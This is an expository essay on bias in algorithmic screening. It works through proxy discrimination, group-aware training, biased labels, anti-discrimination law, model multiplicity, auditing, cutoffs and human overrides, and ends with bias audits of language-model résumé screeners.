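Here P(A | x) is the share of people with inputs x who belong to group A, and m_A(x) is the average label of those members of A. The trainer is not given the group, so the blind score averages the labels of everyone with those inputs. If nearly all of them belong to group B, the blind score is nearly the same as the score a group-aware trainer would give members of B.

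No single input has to track the group closely for this to happen. In the earlier example, all the workers perform equally well, but their managers rate group B ten points too low. With only the district as an input, the blind screener reproduced 3.6 points of that gap. If the applicant's high school is added, and it tracks group as closely as the district does but is unrelated to the district within each group, the gap rises to 5.3 points. A third such input raises it to 6.6, and with enough of them it approaches the full ten. If a company found the district troubling and deleted it, the screener would put more weight on the other inputs and still reproduce much of the gap.

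When several inputs are closely related, the trainer keeps whichever are most useful and may drop the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the absence of race from the finished screener is therefore no evidence that the screener lacks a stand-in for it. The problem is familiar in lending. According to the 2026 review *Bias in AI systems*, credit-scoring models increasingly rely on unusual features such as signals from social networks.

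An input can also differ between groups and still be informative in its own right, as past sales usually are. An auditor can check this by testing whether the input predicts the label *within* each group. In the example, managers give everyone in group B a 60 wherever they live, so the district predicts nothing among members of B, or among members of A. It gets weight only because it reveals a person's group. The check requires knowing each person's group, so a company that never records race cannot run it.

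Hiding information can backfire. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a firm that stops asking about criminal records with a similar firm that collects them in detail. The first firm would not necessarily hire more black applicants. They cite research suggesting that bans on such questions have made employers less willing to hire black applicants, apparently because employers guess at the missing record from race. Those were human decisions, but a group-blind trainer that lost a useful input could similarly rely on proxies.

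A ban on using group membership also gives a prejudiced decision-maker a reason to want more inputs. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove this in a model where the decision-maker values the output of group B at only a fraction λ of its worth. Unable to see the group, this person ranks applicants by

θ(x) × [P(A | x) + λ P(B | x)]

where θ(x) is predicted output. Suppose λ is one half and two applicants would both produce 80. One lives in a district where 20% of applicants are from B, and is worth 80 × 0.9 = 72 to the decision-maker. The other lives where 80% are from B, and is worth 80 × 0.6 = 48. The district has no bearing on output, but the decision-maker wants it because it helps to screen out group B.

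### Ratings that mean different things for men and women

Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of a sales firm to show what a trainer can do with group membership. The firm wants to assign its best clients to the people who will sell the most. Its managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest rating. The label is future sales, which the firm records correctly.

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group will sell 100 while the other half will sell 60. Men who will sell 100 get a high rating, and all other men and all women get a low one. If the rating is its only input, a group-blind trainer must give everyone with a low rating the same score. That score is 73.3, because one-third of them are men who will sell 60 and two-thirds are women, who will sell 80 on average. A group-aware trainer predicts 60 for a man with a low rating and 80 for any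 woman, because the rating doesn't distinguish among women.

The table also includes a trainer that does not use the ratings. In each case the firm gives its best clients to the half of its staff with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

| Trainer | Highly rated men | Low-rated men | Women | Women's share of those chosen | Average sales of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, group-blind | 100 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 33% | 86.7 |
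| Ratings, group-aware | 100 | 60 | 80 | 50% | 90 |
| No ratings | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 80 |

Giving the trainer data on sex raises women's share from a third to a half and increases the firm's sales. Dropping the ratings also helps women, but it removes the firm's only means of finding the strong men.

Knowing each employee's group doesn't recover the information that managers failed to record. All women score 80, so the firm still can't tell strong women from weak ones. If it had good clients for only a quarter of its staff, all those clients would go to men under either of the screeners that use ratings. In the article's version, the inputs also include past sales, which a group-aware trainer could use instead of ratings for women. But the sample would need to include enough women for the trainer to detect that their ratings are worthless.

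The same remedy works for the referral example in the previous section, where a referral was a good sign in group A and meant nothing in group B. A group-aware trainer would score members of A at 60 with a referral and 50 without one, and everyone in B at 55. The gap would disappear even if few of the cases came from B, as long as there were enough for a reliable average.

A footnote in the article applies the idea to courts. In an imagined city, black and white residents commit crimes equally often and the police catch every offender, but half of all arrests of black residents are false. A judge wants to predict who will miss a court date. Black defendants have longer arrest records for the same behaviour, so a group-blind trainer overstates their risk. A group-aware trainer gives each past arrest less weight for black defendants, which makes the predictions equal for the two groups. This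 works because the records of missed court dates are accurate. If the label were a new arrest, it would include false arrests too, and the trainer would have no reliable data with which to correct for them.

### The college-admissions simulation

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea with a national survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. They kept 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. They used high-school grades, test scores, courses and activities to predict whose college grade average would end up below 2.75. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the black students fell below that mark.

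The researchers trained three models. The group-blind model did not use race as a predictor. The second model also left race out, but the researchers first adjusted every input so that its average was the same for black and white students. The group-aware model included race. The researchers then simulated a college that admits the top half of the sample, and compared the models at the point where 14% of those admitted would have low grades.

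| Model | Black share of those admitted |
|---|---|
| Group-blind | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted for race | 11% |
| Group-aware | 19% |

Black students make up about 10% of the sample. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the race-blind model does worse because high-school records predict college grades differently for black and white students, so a single set of weights misranks black applicants. The race-aware model put some black applicants in the safest tenth, while the blind model put the same applicants in the second-riskiest tenth. A college using the blind model would turn away some strong black applicants and admit weaker ones in their place.

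The figures do not show what would happen if a college simply added race to the inputs. To find the possible combinations of diversity and grades, the researchers ranked black and white applicants on separate lists and selected black applicants from the top of their list until they reached a target share. They did this for all three models, so even the "blind" result comes from a decision rule that uses race. With separate lists, a model can do better only by ranking people more accurately within each race. A college with one list and one cutoff might get a very different result. In that case, the group-aware model could lower the black share, since black students in the sample had lower grades on average.

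The small number of black students is another reason for caution. A tenth of them is only 47 people, so a few unusual cases could account for the largest disagreements between the models. Half of the full sample is about 2,370 places, and 19% of those is about 450, so if each student counted equally, the college would be admitting nearly every black student in the data. The order of the black list would then hardly matter, although the aware model's advantage is supposed to be that it orders the list better. The direction of the result is plausible, but a real college should not expect a figure of 19%.

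The sample also leaves out anyone who never got into a four-year college, so it has the selective-labels problem. The students attended many colleges, where the same grade can mean different things. The public version of the survey also has no SAT or ACT scores.

### The equity irrelevance result

The simulation used the models for prediction and the separate lists for diversity. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this division of labour is the right one in general. They imagine a planner who wants good outcomes but also cares about equity, and who controls both the trainer and the decision rule. The planner has a limited number of places and values the outcomes of group g at ψ_g per unit. If θ(g, x) is the average outcome of interest for people in group g with inputs x, the best use of the places is to rank everyone by

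ψ_g × θ(g, x)

and go down the list until the places run out. This is the same as setting a separate cutoff for each group. If the planner gives group B a weight of 1.25 and group A a weight of 1, a cutoff of 80 for A becomes a cutoff of 64 for B. A planner who cares more about equity changes the weights and therefore the cutoffs. The predictions θ stay the same, which is why the economists call the result *equity irrelevance*.

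With accurate predictions and a suitable decision rule, a planner can achieve anything that could be achieved by blinding the trainer or requiring it to satisfy a fairness test. Blinding the trainer only makes it harder to find the best candidates in each group.

This result assumes that the planner can set different cutoffs by group. If the law requires one rule for everybody, the planner can help group B only by favouring applicants whose other characteristics suggest that they belong to it. This is the prejudiced decision-maker's formula with λ above 1, and equity then affects the ranking within each group. The result also assumes that everyone agrees on the outcome of interest, but the hospital and its patients did not agree on it. In their shorter paper of the same year, Rambachan and colleagues describe such results as "limited by their assumptions".

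### When the label is biased

Rambachan and colleagues state that their result holds even when labels are biased, while Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that an extra input can do harm when the label is biased. The two results are consistent because they assume different uses of the score. In Rambachan and colleagues' model, a planner with a large sample trains an accurate predictor of the label, then uses prior beliefs about how the label relates to the outcome of interest to convert each prediction into a prediction of that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues study a builder who uses the predicted label as it is.

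Much depends on the conversion. Suppose half of the people with one past arrest come from heavily policed neighbourhoods, where the police catch 80% of reoffenders, and half come from lightly policed ones, where they catch 40%.

| Neighbourhood | Will reoffend | Will be rearrested (label) | Score without neighbourhood | Score with neighbourhood | Score after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
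| Heavily policed | 30% | 24% | 20% | 24% | 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30% |
| Lightly policed | 40% | 16% | 20% | 16% | 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40% |

If the screener isn't given people's neighbourhood, it scores everyone at 20%, which is too low but doesn't put anyone in the wrong order. If it is given the neighbourhood, it ranks people from heavily policed areas as higher risk when they are actually lower risk. A builder who knows how often the police catch people in each area can correct the scores exactly by dividing by those rates, so the neighbourhood is worth including only if the builder knows them.

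Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a rule for the simplest case, where predictions change linearly with the extra input. The builder should exclude the input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the label and to the true outcome in opposite directions. Since the true outcome is usually unrecorded, they suggest collecting it for a small subset of people, which may be enough to show which set of inputs works better even if it is too small to train on. If that isn't possible, a builder can simulate the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the choice of inputs changes.

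Race and sex can also be harmful inputs of this sort. Giving the trainer each person's sex undid the managers' bias when their ratings were an input and sales were the label. If the ratings are the label, the same information only helps the trainer reproduce that bias. The case for group-aware training therefore depends on having a label more trustworthy than the inputs.

### Is group-aware training itself discrimination?

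Group-aware training may be unlawful even where it helps a disadvantaged group. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that American courts will probably regard such methods as "algorithmic affirmative action" and that the methods risk violating equal protection. Courts had increasingly rejected formal, numerical weights for race in university admissions, whatever their purpose. Ho told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that blindness is often a much inferior solution. He and Xiang look for a legal basis for group-aware methods in government contracting law, which has long allowed some explicit preferences. Under that law, a government body would have to show that its own past discrimination had contributed to the disparity. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, raises the same problem for employers, using the example of a promotion to captain, and regards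 a race-aware constraint as disparate treatment on its face. His preferred defence is that the law permits some voluntary affirmative action by employers.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim disputes these scholars' starting point. She argues that affirmative-action law applies only to practices that discriminate, and that many uses of race in building a screener don't. Suppose a company finds that supervisors consistently mark down black employees who are just as productive as others, and deletes the supervisors' ratings from the inputs. The company had to look at race to discover this. White employees may lose an advantage, but Kim argues that they were never entitled to a model that unfairly favored them. In her view, choosing a better label, as the hospital researchers did, is also lawful, because no one is judged on the basis of race.

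She thinks separate cutoffs or adjusted scores that aim at proportional results are probably unlawful. Title VII specifically forbids adjusting employment-test scores by race, though a screener that works from résumés may not count as a test. This is a difficulty for the equity irrelevance result, which relies entirely on such rules to achieve equity.

Some methods fall between these, using race in training but hiding it from the finished screener. Several vendors of hiring software advertise this approach, probably to signal that they comply with the law. Kim doubts that the distinction between training and prediction should decide whether a use of race is lawful. A builder could use race in training to find good proxies for it and then use those proxies to exclude people, which would be intentional discrimination even though race is not an input to the screener. She also argues that a screener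 may sometimes use race lawfully. For example, she conjectures that unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for minorities than for white people. A race-blind model would count it equally against everyone, while a race-aware model would adjust its weight by race without giving either group a fixed advantage.

The sales firm shows why courts may find this distinction hard to apply. One can describe its group-aware screener as ignoring women's ratings, which sounds like removing a bias. But the same screener is also

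score = 60 + 40 × (high rating) + 20 × (woman)

which adds 20 points for every woman. The two descriptions give identical scores to everyone, and a man with a low rating could point to the second one.

He could also argue that he lost the good clients because of his sex. Kim answers such claims by arguing that there is no single correct model to compare the result with, since builders make many choices and any of them could have changed one person's score. A race-aware model may also raise the chances of some white applicants while lowering those of others. This answer is persuasive when a company rebuilds its whole system. It is less so here, because the same trainer without sex as an input is an obvious comparison, and adding sex drops every low-rated man from 73.3 to 60. The company would have to rely on Kim's other argument, that the man had no right to the 73.3 because it depended on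 the managers' discrimination against women.

Her article also predates *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court reasoned in part that when places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. The Court did not consider how to train a model, but its decision makes the admissions simulation's separate lists very hard to defend today and weakens any argument that using race harms nobody.

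There is also a moral objection that people should not get a different score because of how others of their race or sex behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues respond that all prediction groups people with similar records, and that no employer could predict anything if everyone were wholly unlike everyone else. Someone can accept this defense of prediction in general and still think that race and sex are the wrong groups to use. Kim responds more specifically that using race does not reduce a person to their race when it only changes how the model uses other facts about them.

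Group-aware training can also work against the people it is supposed to help. In another of the 2019 article's cases, a firm wants managers who will stay, and its records correctly show that women are more likely to leave within five years. A trainer given applicants' sex will mark women down for this, which the law forbids as disparate treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that prohibition, so they cannot be arguing that a trainer should always be given applicants' sex. A narrower rule would allow it only where a company can show that an input misrepresents one group, as the sales firm could by comparing women's ratings with their sales. The retention records contain no such error. Hiding sex would only partly protect women, though, because other inputs, such as gaps in employment, could reveal much of the same information.

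## Can the screener discriminate in ways its trainer did not settle?

The label, the training sample and the inputs can all bring bias into a screener. Kleinberg and colleagues write that the screener itself "cannot add more bias than what has appeared in the construction procedure". If they are right, nobody needs to search the finished screener for bias that did not come from its construction.

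### The argument for the claim

Kleinberg and colleagues begin by comparing the screener with a human resources manager, who may rank a less productive white applicant above a more productive minority applicant, whatever criteria the firm has announced, and may not know why. A screener cannot deviate like this, because the training data determine which inputs it uses and how it weights them. Anyone with access to the finished screener can run it on a whole population, or change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that its decisions need never come as a surprise.

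This argument combines the claim that a finished screener has no discretion with the claim that the outcome, the inputs and the past cases leave the trainer only one screener to return.

The claim that the screener has no discretion is very nearly true. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept trained models fixed and changed only the arithmetic used to run them. They used four public datasets, covering income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. Standard 32-bit arithmetic changed no decision by any of their logistic regressions, neural networks or tree models. Less precise arithmetic, which some software uses by default because it is faster, changed a few. On an Apple chip, it changed 31 of one neural network's 75,763 decisions about employment status. All 31 people moved from just below the cutoff to just above it, and 27 were men.

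### One specification, many screeners

The claim that the trainer can return only one screener is much weaker, though it holds for some methods. Ordinary least squares has a single best solution for a given table. But the builder must first decide which rows to train on and which to set aside for validation, and *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out that a different split gives different weights. Many other methods also involve chance in the fitting. A neural network usually starts from random weights and works through the cases in random order. A number called the *seed* controls these random draws. Builders also try various settings, such as the size of the penalty for complexity, in a process called *tuning*.

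Different seeds, splits and settings often produce screeners that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. It arises because models can make the same number of errors but make them about different people. In an example from Black and colleagues, a model that misclassifies one person in ten could be wrong about any of the ten, so there are ten possible models with the same accuracy.

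Two equally accurate screeners can also differ in how many people they approve from each group. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. One screener's only mistakes are approving a man who would default and rejecting a woman who would repay, so it approves four men and two women. Another's only mistakes are approving a man who would default and rejecting a man who would repay, so it approves three men and three women. Both are right about eight of the ten applicants.

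Two such screeners can differ only so much, because when they give one person opposite yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two screeners that are each 90% accurate can disagree about at most 20% of people, and two perfect ones cannot disagree at all. In theory, unlimited data would also remove the problem, because there would then be a single best predictor for the trainer to find, but real companies have limited data.

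In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues measured how much retraining alone can change a screener's results. They used the Adult income data, the Folktables employment data and American mortgage records. From each dataset they drew 3,000 records to stand in for a company's own data, trained 5,000 screeners on random splits of those records, and tested every screener on the full dataset. They did this with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, and repeated the procedure 45 times. The gap between the groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% between the most and least equal screeners. Accuracy usually varied by less than 5% across screeners.

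Those are the extremes among thousands of runs, and most screeners fell much closer together. A sample of 3,000 is also small. Large lenders train on hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect those lenders' screeners to vary less. Still, the experiment shows that runs made in good faith with the same label, inputs and data can treat groups differently, sometimes by a lot.

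A more reassuring case comes from Catalonia's prisons, which have used a tool named RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements from the same 43 facts about each inmate, and collected 78 scoring formulas with similar accuracy. The formulas gave these facts very different weights. Yet for a random inmate released in 2019, two formulas picked at random made the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the inmates. The paper also proved that agreement between pairs could have been as low as 54% for 78 formulas that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the models Singh and Castillo started from. Actual agreement was much higher because the formulas tended to be wrong about the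 same people.

The researchers had searched for formulas with small differences in error rates between groups, so the study can't show how differently 78 formulas chosen without that constraint would treat those groups. But it shows that formulas with matching group statistics can still give the same person different predictions. For about 30% of the inmates, or some 560 people, the prediction depended on which formula the prison service adopted. Most of them had scores near the cutoff. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that one person's prediction reverses within a set of equally good models.

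### Does multiplicity refute the claim?

The claim survives if the seed, the split and the tuning count as part of the trainer. The earlier notation then needs one more ingredient:

s = T(sample, label, inputs, loss, family, z)

Here z stands for the seed, the split and the settings. If z is recorded, anyone can rerun the trainer and get the same screener, at least on the same hardware and software. After training, somebody also chooses which of several finished screeners to use. If that choice counts as part of construction too, the screener still adds nothing of its own.

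But counting the random seed as a human choice makes the claim less useful. Kleinberg and colleagues want to trace a disparity to a human choice so that a court can ask whether the choice was reasonable. A company can give reasons for predicting first-year sales, but not for using seed 41 instead of seed 42. If seed 41 happens to produce a wider gap, part of the disparity comes from a random draw that nobody thought about.

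The score-gap equation can show this part separately. Let G(z) be the score gap that a particular run produces, and let Ḡ be the average over all the runs the company might have made. The training-procedure term then splits in two:

D(t∘r) − D(h∘r) = [Ḡ − D(h∘r)] + [G(z) − Ḡ]

The part with Ḡ − D(h∘r) is the typical effect of training this way on this sample. The part with G(z) − Ḡ is the chance variation of a single run, and it averages to zero if the company trains once and uses the result.

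When the company trains many screeners and compares them, it can choose among gaps that arose by chance. Suppose the gap varies between runs according to a normal distribution, with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2. A single run will probably give a gap between 8 and 12. If the company trains 100 screeners, it can expect a gap of about 15 if it keeps the most unequal one and about 5 if it keeps the most equal. The choice among finished screeners can therefore matter as much as the choice of label or inputs, and an investigator should examine it too.

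A company can also avoid picking a single formula. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 formulas assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the models that began the search, but it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0%. Data on past inmates cannot show whether that trade-off is worth making, so the prison service would have to decide.

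### What retraining can and cannot detect

Kleinberg and colleagues rely on an outsider to detect when someone has altered a screener by hand or fitted it badly. The outsider retrains from the same materials and checks whether the predictions improve. This remedy works best when the interference is crude.

Suppose a screener's scores are right on average for women, and a designer then subtracts d points from every woman's score. The average squared error rises by w × d², where w is women's share of applicants. With equal numbers of men and women and a penalty of 4 points, the rise is 8. If the original screener had an average squared error of 300, which is plausible when workers' output varies a lot, the altered one is less than 3% worse. The harm to women grows in proportion to the penalty, but the loss of accuracy grows with its square, so a small penalty reduces accuracy very little. An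 auditor who knows each applicant's sex could detect the penalty more easily by comparing women's average scores under the two screeners, which should differ by the full 4 points.

Careless tuning can also go unnoticed when the group it harms is small. Suppose group B supplies 5% of the cases, and the company's screener is wrong about 30% of them when 20% was achievable. Fixing this would raise overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. An auditor who checks only overall accuracy could easily mistake that difference for ordinary variation between runs, even though a third of the errors about group B were avoidable. Checking accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem, if the data include enough members of B.

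The remedy fails completely against a designer who chooses among good screeners. In the earlier example, the company trains 100 equally accurate screeners and keeps the one with a gap of 15 points. The auditor retrains from the same materials and gets a screener with the same accuracy and a gap of about 10 points. The company passes because the auditor cannot predict any better than the company did. Running the trainer with the company's own seed does not help, because it reproduces the company's screener exactly and does not reveal that the company tried 99 other seeds. This kind of search can be very cheap. Hays and colleagues estimate from their own computing time that each model costs $0.00004, so 5,000 models would cost about 20 cents.

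The auditor has to compare gaps as well as accuracy, and retrain many times, to catch this designer. In the example, only about six runs in a thousand would give a gap of 15 or more, so the company's screener would look suspicious. This would not be proof, because if a thousand honest companies each trained once, about six would get such a gap by bad luck. With a full log of the company's runs, the auditor could tell deliberate choice from bad luck. Black and colleagues want firms to document their search through possible models, as part of a proposed legal duty to look for less discriminatory ones.

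The auditor also has to decide what "better" means, because two auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same predictions. On the 2019 releases, RisCanvi was right for 71.5% of inmates and the formulas that Singh and Castillo started from were right for 64.6%, so by that measure retraining made the predictions worse. But RisCanvi was right more often largely because it predicted that almost nobody would reoffend, and it missed 84.3% of the people who did. The new formulas missed 17.0%. When the researchers averaged the accuracy for reoffenders with the accuracy for everyone else, RisCanvi scored 55.3% and the new formulas 70.0%. The researchers had far more data than RisCanvi's builders, so the comparison was not on equal terms.

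### The effect of the cutoff

Suppose a finished screener's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in groups A and B, and B's average is half a standard deviation below A's. The share of a group that scores above a cutoff c is 1 − Φ(c − m), where m is the group's average and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table shows three cutoffs, in standard deviations from A's average.

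| Cutoff | Selected from A | Selected from B | Difference (points) | B's selection rate ÷ A's | B's rejection rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 0.82 | 1.94 |

The screener and the score gap are the same in every row. With equal numbers of applicants from each group, 11% of all applicants pass the strictest cutoff and 77% pass the loosest. A company that moved from the strictest to the loosest because business was booming would nearly double its ratio of selection rates without changing the trainer. It would also go from failing to passing the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

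A loose cutoff is not necessarily fairer. The difference between the two groups' rejection rates, in percentage points, is largest for cutoffs near the middle and smallest at the strictest of the three. The ratio of B's rejection rate to A's rises steadily as the cutoff falls, and at the loosest cutoff, members of B are almost twice as likely as members of A to be rejected. Someone could therefore make the company look better or worse by choosing which measure to report.

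Zhang and Chu found a cutoff effect in real data. A compressed version of a large language model that predicted employment status gave people higher scores than the original did, so 54% of them cleared the same cutoff instead of 45%. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, below the study's limit of 5 points. When the researchers moved the cutoff so that the compressed model selected as many people as the original had, the gap was 5.4 points, so most of the apparent improvement had come from selecting more people.

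The cutoff also affects whose decisions depend on arbitrary differences between screeners. A small change in a score can reverse a decision only if the score was already close to the cutoff. In the example, 4.8% of group A and 2.6% of group B lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of a cutoff of 1. With a cutoff of −1, those shares are 4.8% of A and 7.0% of B. A new seed that made small random changes to everyone's scores would therefore reverse a larger share of decisions in A with the higher cutoff and in B with the lower one.

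### Use on a new population

A screener that treats groups well where its builder trained it may not do so elsewhere. Suppose a company trains one in a city where half the workers in each group hold a trade certificate. Workers with the certificate produce 80 units and workers without it produce 60, so the screener scores them 80 and 60. Both groups have an average score of 70.

The company then uses the same screener in a second city, where 60% of group A and 20% of group B hold the certificate. If the certificate indicates the same output there, every score is still accurate. The average score is 72 for A and 64 for B, and a cutoff of 70 selects 60% of A and 20% of B. The 8-point gap reflects a real difference in average output, which Kleinberg and colleagues would count as structural disadvantage.

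Suppose instead that members of B in the second city learn the trade through apprenticeships that give no certificate, and that members without a certificate produce 75. Group B's true average is then 76, higher than A's, but its average score is still 64. In the score-gap equation, structural disadvantage becomes −4, the inputs term becomes 8, and the training term becomes 4. All three terms were zero in the first city with the same screener. The terms depend on both the screener and the people it scores, so nobody can certify a screener as unbiased for every population it might score.

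Running the screener on the new applicants would not reveal which story is true, because the scores and selections are identical in both. Kleinberg and colleagues are right that a company can simulate its decisions in advance, but it needs outcomes from the second city to find out whether those decisions are good. With outcomes, it can compare people who have the same inputs. Pfohl and colleagues recommend a version of this comparison that reweights the groups to have the same mix of inputs and then measures performance again. The difference in performance disappears if the groups differ only in their mix of inputs, but it would remain in the apprenticeship story. They recommend reweighting because even the best possible predictor usually has different error rates for groups with different mixes of inputs, so unequal error rates alone do not show that a screener has failed to carry over.

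The Catalan data show how much a group comparison can change over time. Singh and Castillo measured how often each model flagged people who did not reoffend, and took the largest difference between any two groups. For RisCanvi, this difference rose from 4.9 percentage points among people released between 2010 and 2014 to 7.5 among those released in 2019. For the formulas that began their search, it fell from 30.1 points on the training data to 2.5 on the 2019 releases. Chance probably explains some of this, since certain groups were small, and only 655 of the 17,542 releases in the full dataset were of women. The population also changed, with its reoffending rate falling from 44% in the earlier period to 29% in 2019. An auditor who approved or rejected either model based on the earlier figures would have had little idea of the later ones.

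### When people override the score

Many organisations let staff override the screener's recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues mention this only in footnotes, where they concede that overrides bring back the ambiguity of human judgement. They add that, with proper records, anyone can see exactly when a person overrode the algorithm.

Overrides can greatly change a disparity even if they are confined to close calls. In the middle row of the cutoff example, the company selects 50% of A and 30.9% of B. In each group, another 19.1% of applicants score less than half a standard deviation below the cutoff. Suppose managers select 40% of these near misses from A but only 10% from B. The company now selects 57.7% of A and 32.8% of B, and the difference has grown from 19.1 to 24.9 percentage points. An audit of the screener would not reveal this increase, because the overrides leave every score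 unchanged.

Staff can also use their discretion to correct a screener's mistakes. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the doctors' choices raised the black share of enrolled patients above what random picks within each score band would have produced, but closed only about a tenth of the gap between those picks and picks by predicted chronic conditions. The doctors were choosing within bands set by the cost-based score, and might never have considered a patient whose score was too low. Enrolment may also have depended on which patients agreed to join, so the figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone.

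Discretion can also do harm. If the company in Cowgill's hiring experiment had let its recruiters overrule the model, it would probably have missed some of its best hires.

Overrides also produce selective labels for the next screener. If managers keep hiring applicants from A who scored just below the cutoff, the company will learn how low-scoring members of A perform on the job, but much less about similar members of B.

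## Does the distinction hold when a language model does the screening?

In the examples so far, the trainer has learned from a table of past cases. Employers increasingly use large language models instead, which can judge a résumé without the firm's own records. Developers build these models in two rounds. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of general text. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further on example answers, and on ratings of its own answers by people or other software, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably.

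An employer or a vendor of hiring software then writes a *prompt*, the instructions sent to the model with each résumé. They might describe the vacancy and ask for a yes or no on an interview, a score from 1 to 5, or a ranking of several applicants. A lender can likewise send a loan file and ask for a decision and the reasons for it.

Some systems involve no question at all. An *embedding model* turns each document into a list of numbers, a for the résumé and b for the job description, and the software ranks résumés by

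similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This value is largest when the two lists point in the same direction, so the résumés most similar to the job description rank highest.

### Which part is the trainer?

Write M for the finished model, p for the prompt and x for one applicant's file. Then

M = T(text, example answers, ratings)

s(x) = M(p, x)

M alone is not a screener, since the same model can also translate letters or write software. It becomes one when somebody fixes p.

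| Part of the system | Counterpart in the two-stage account | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| General text and next-word prediction | The trainer's sample, label and loss | Developer |
| Example answers and ratings | A further sample and label | Developer |
| Description of the job and of a good applicant | Part of the objective | Employer or vendor |
| Résumé or loan file | Inputs | Employer or vendor |
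| Model with a fixed prompt | Screener | Developer and employer together |
| Cutoff, or an instruction such as "top 10%" | Decision rule | Employer or vendor |

The biggest change with a language model is that training ends before anyone has defined the job. The training labels are the next word in a text and, later, the preferred answer to a prompt. Neither label measures job performance, and the sample doesn't include the firm's own workers. There is also no validation on held-out cases, the last of the five steps in building a screener, unless the employer collects outcomes for that purpose.

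A prompt serves only some of the functions of a training objective. When the real-estate company replaced first-year sales with a two-year average, its trainer computed new weights from the company's records, and Ana moved ahead of Ben. With a language model, the company would edit a sentence in the prompt instead. Ana might still move ahead, but only if the model had learned from general text that the benefits of schooling come later, and the change would not be based on the company's records. A prompt also seldom specifies a loss. An employer can write "avoid risky hires" without deciding how many good applicants it would turn away to avoid one bad one.

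This makes the score-gap equation much less useful. An employer who later measures true output can still calculate D(f) and the gap in scores. But the steps in between require a recorded measure that the builder chose and a best predictor of that measure, and there may be neither when a language model does the screening. The employer would then know the size of the gap but couldn't divide it among the choices that produced it.

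The thesis that the screener results mechanically from human choices still holds for a language model, but in a weaker form. People still choose the training text, the ratings and the prompt. But a developer who rates answers for helpfulness has not decided what makes a good accountant, so a court has no specific choice to question.

### The 2019 scope conditions

Kleinberg and colleagues' account applies only when decisions are repeated and people can store and inspect the trainer, screener and dataset. Hiring is repetitive enough, but the repetition doesn't help when a language model does the screening, because the trainer never receives the outcomes of past applicants.

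Whether the storage condition holds depends on how the employer gets the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, and an employer who downloads them can keep an exact copy of the screener, though usually not the training data. Other models run only on the provider's servers, where the provider can change them without changing their names, so an audit may go out of date without anyone noticing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) therefore compared tests of five models on an investment task from 14 September and 18 October 2026, all served under unchanged names. An employer using such a model can keep its prompts, the résumés and the answers, but not the screener itself.

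Even an unchanged model may accept a résumé one day and reject the same résumé the next, because the software often picks words at random according to their predicted probabilities.

Anyone with access to the model can still change one fact about an applicant and see whether the output changes. Economists have long tested human employers this way. In a field experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés that were identical except for the names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Researchers have now run many such tests on language models.

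### Audits that change the name

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added names associated with black or white men or women to the résumés, then checked which versions came closest to the job descriptions. White names did significantly better than black names in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names did significantly better than men's in 11.1%. These percentages do not measure the size of the advantage. The result also depended on how common the names were in ordinary text. Matching the black and white names by frequency in a different way could reverse which race's names did better in most tests.

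Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept each model fixed and changed the prompt. All their prompts warned against discrimination, and when they gave little other context, racial gaps in interview recommendations were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for identical white applicants. In Mistral Small, a smaller open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured black and female applicants. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

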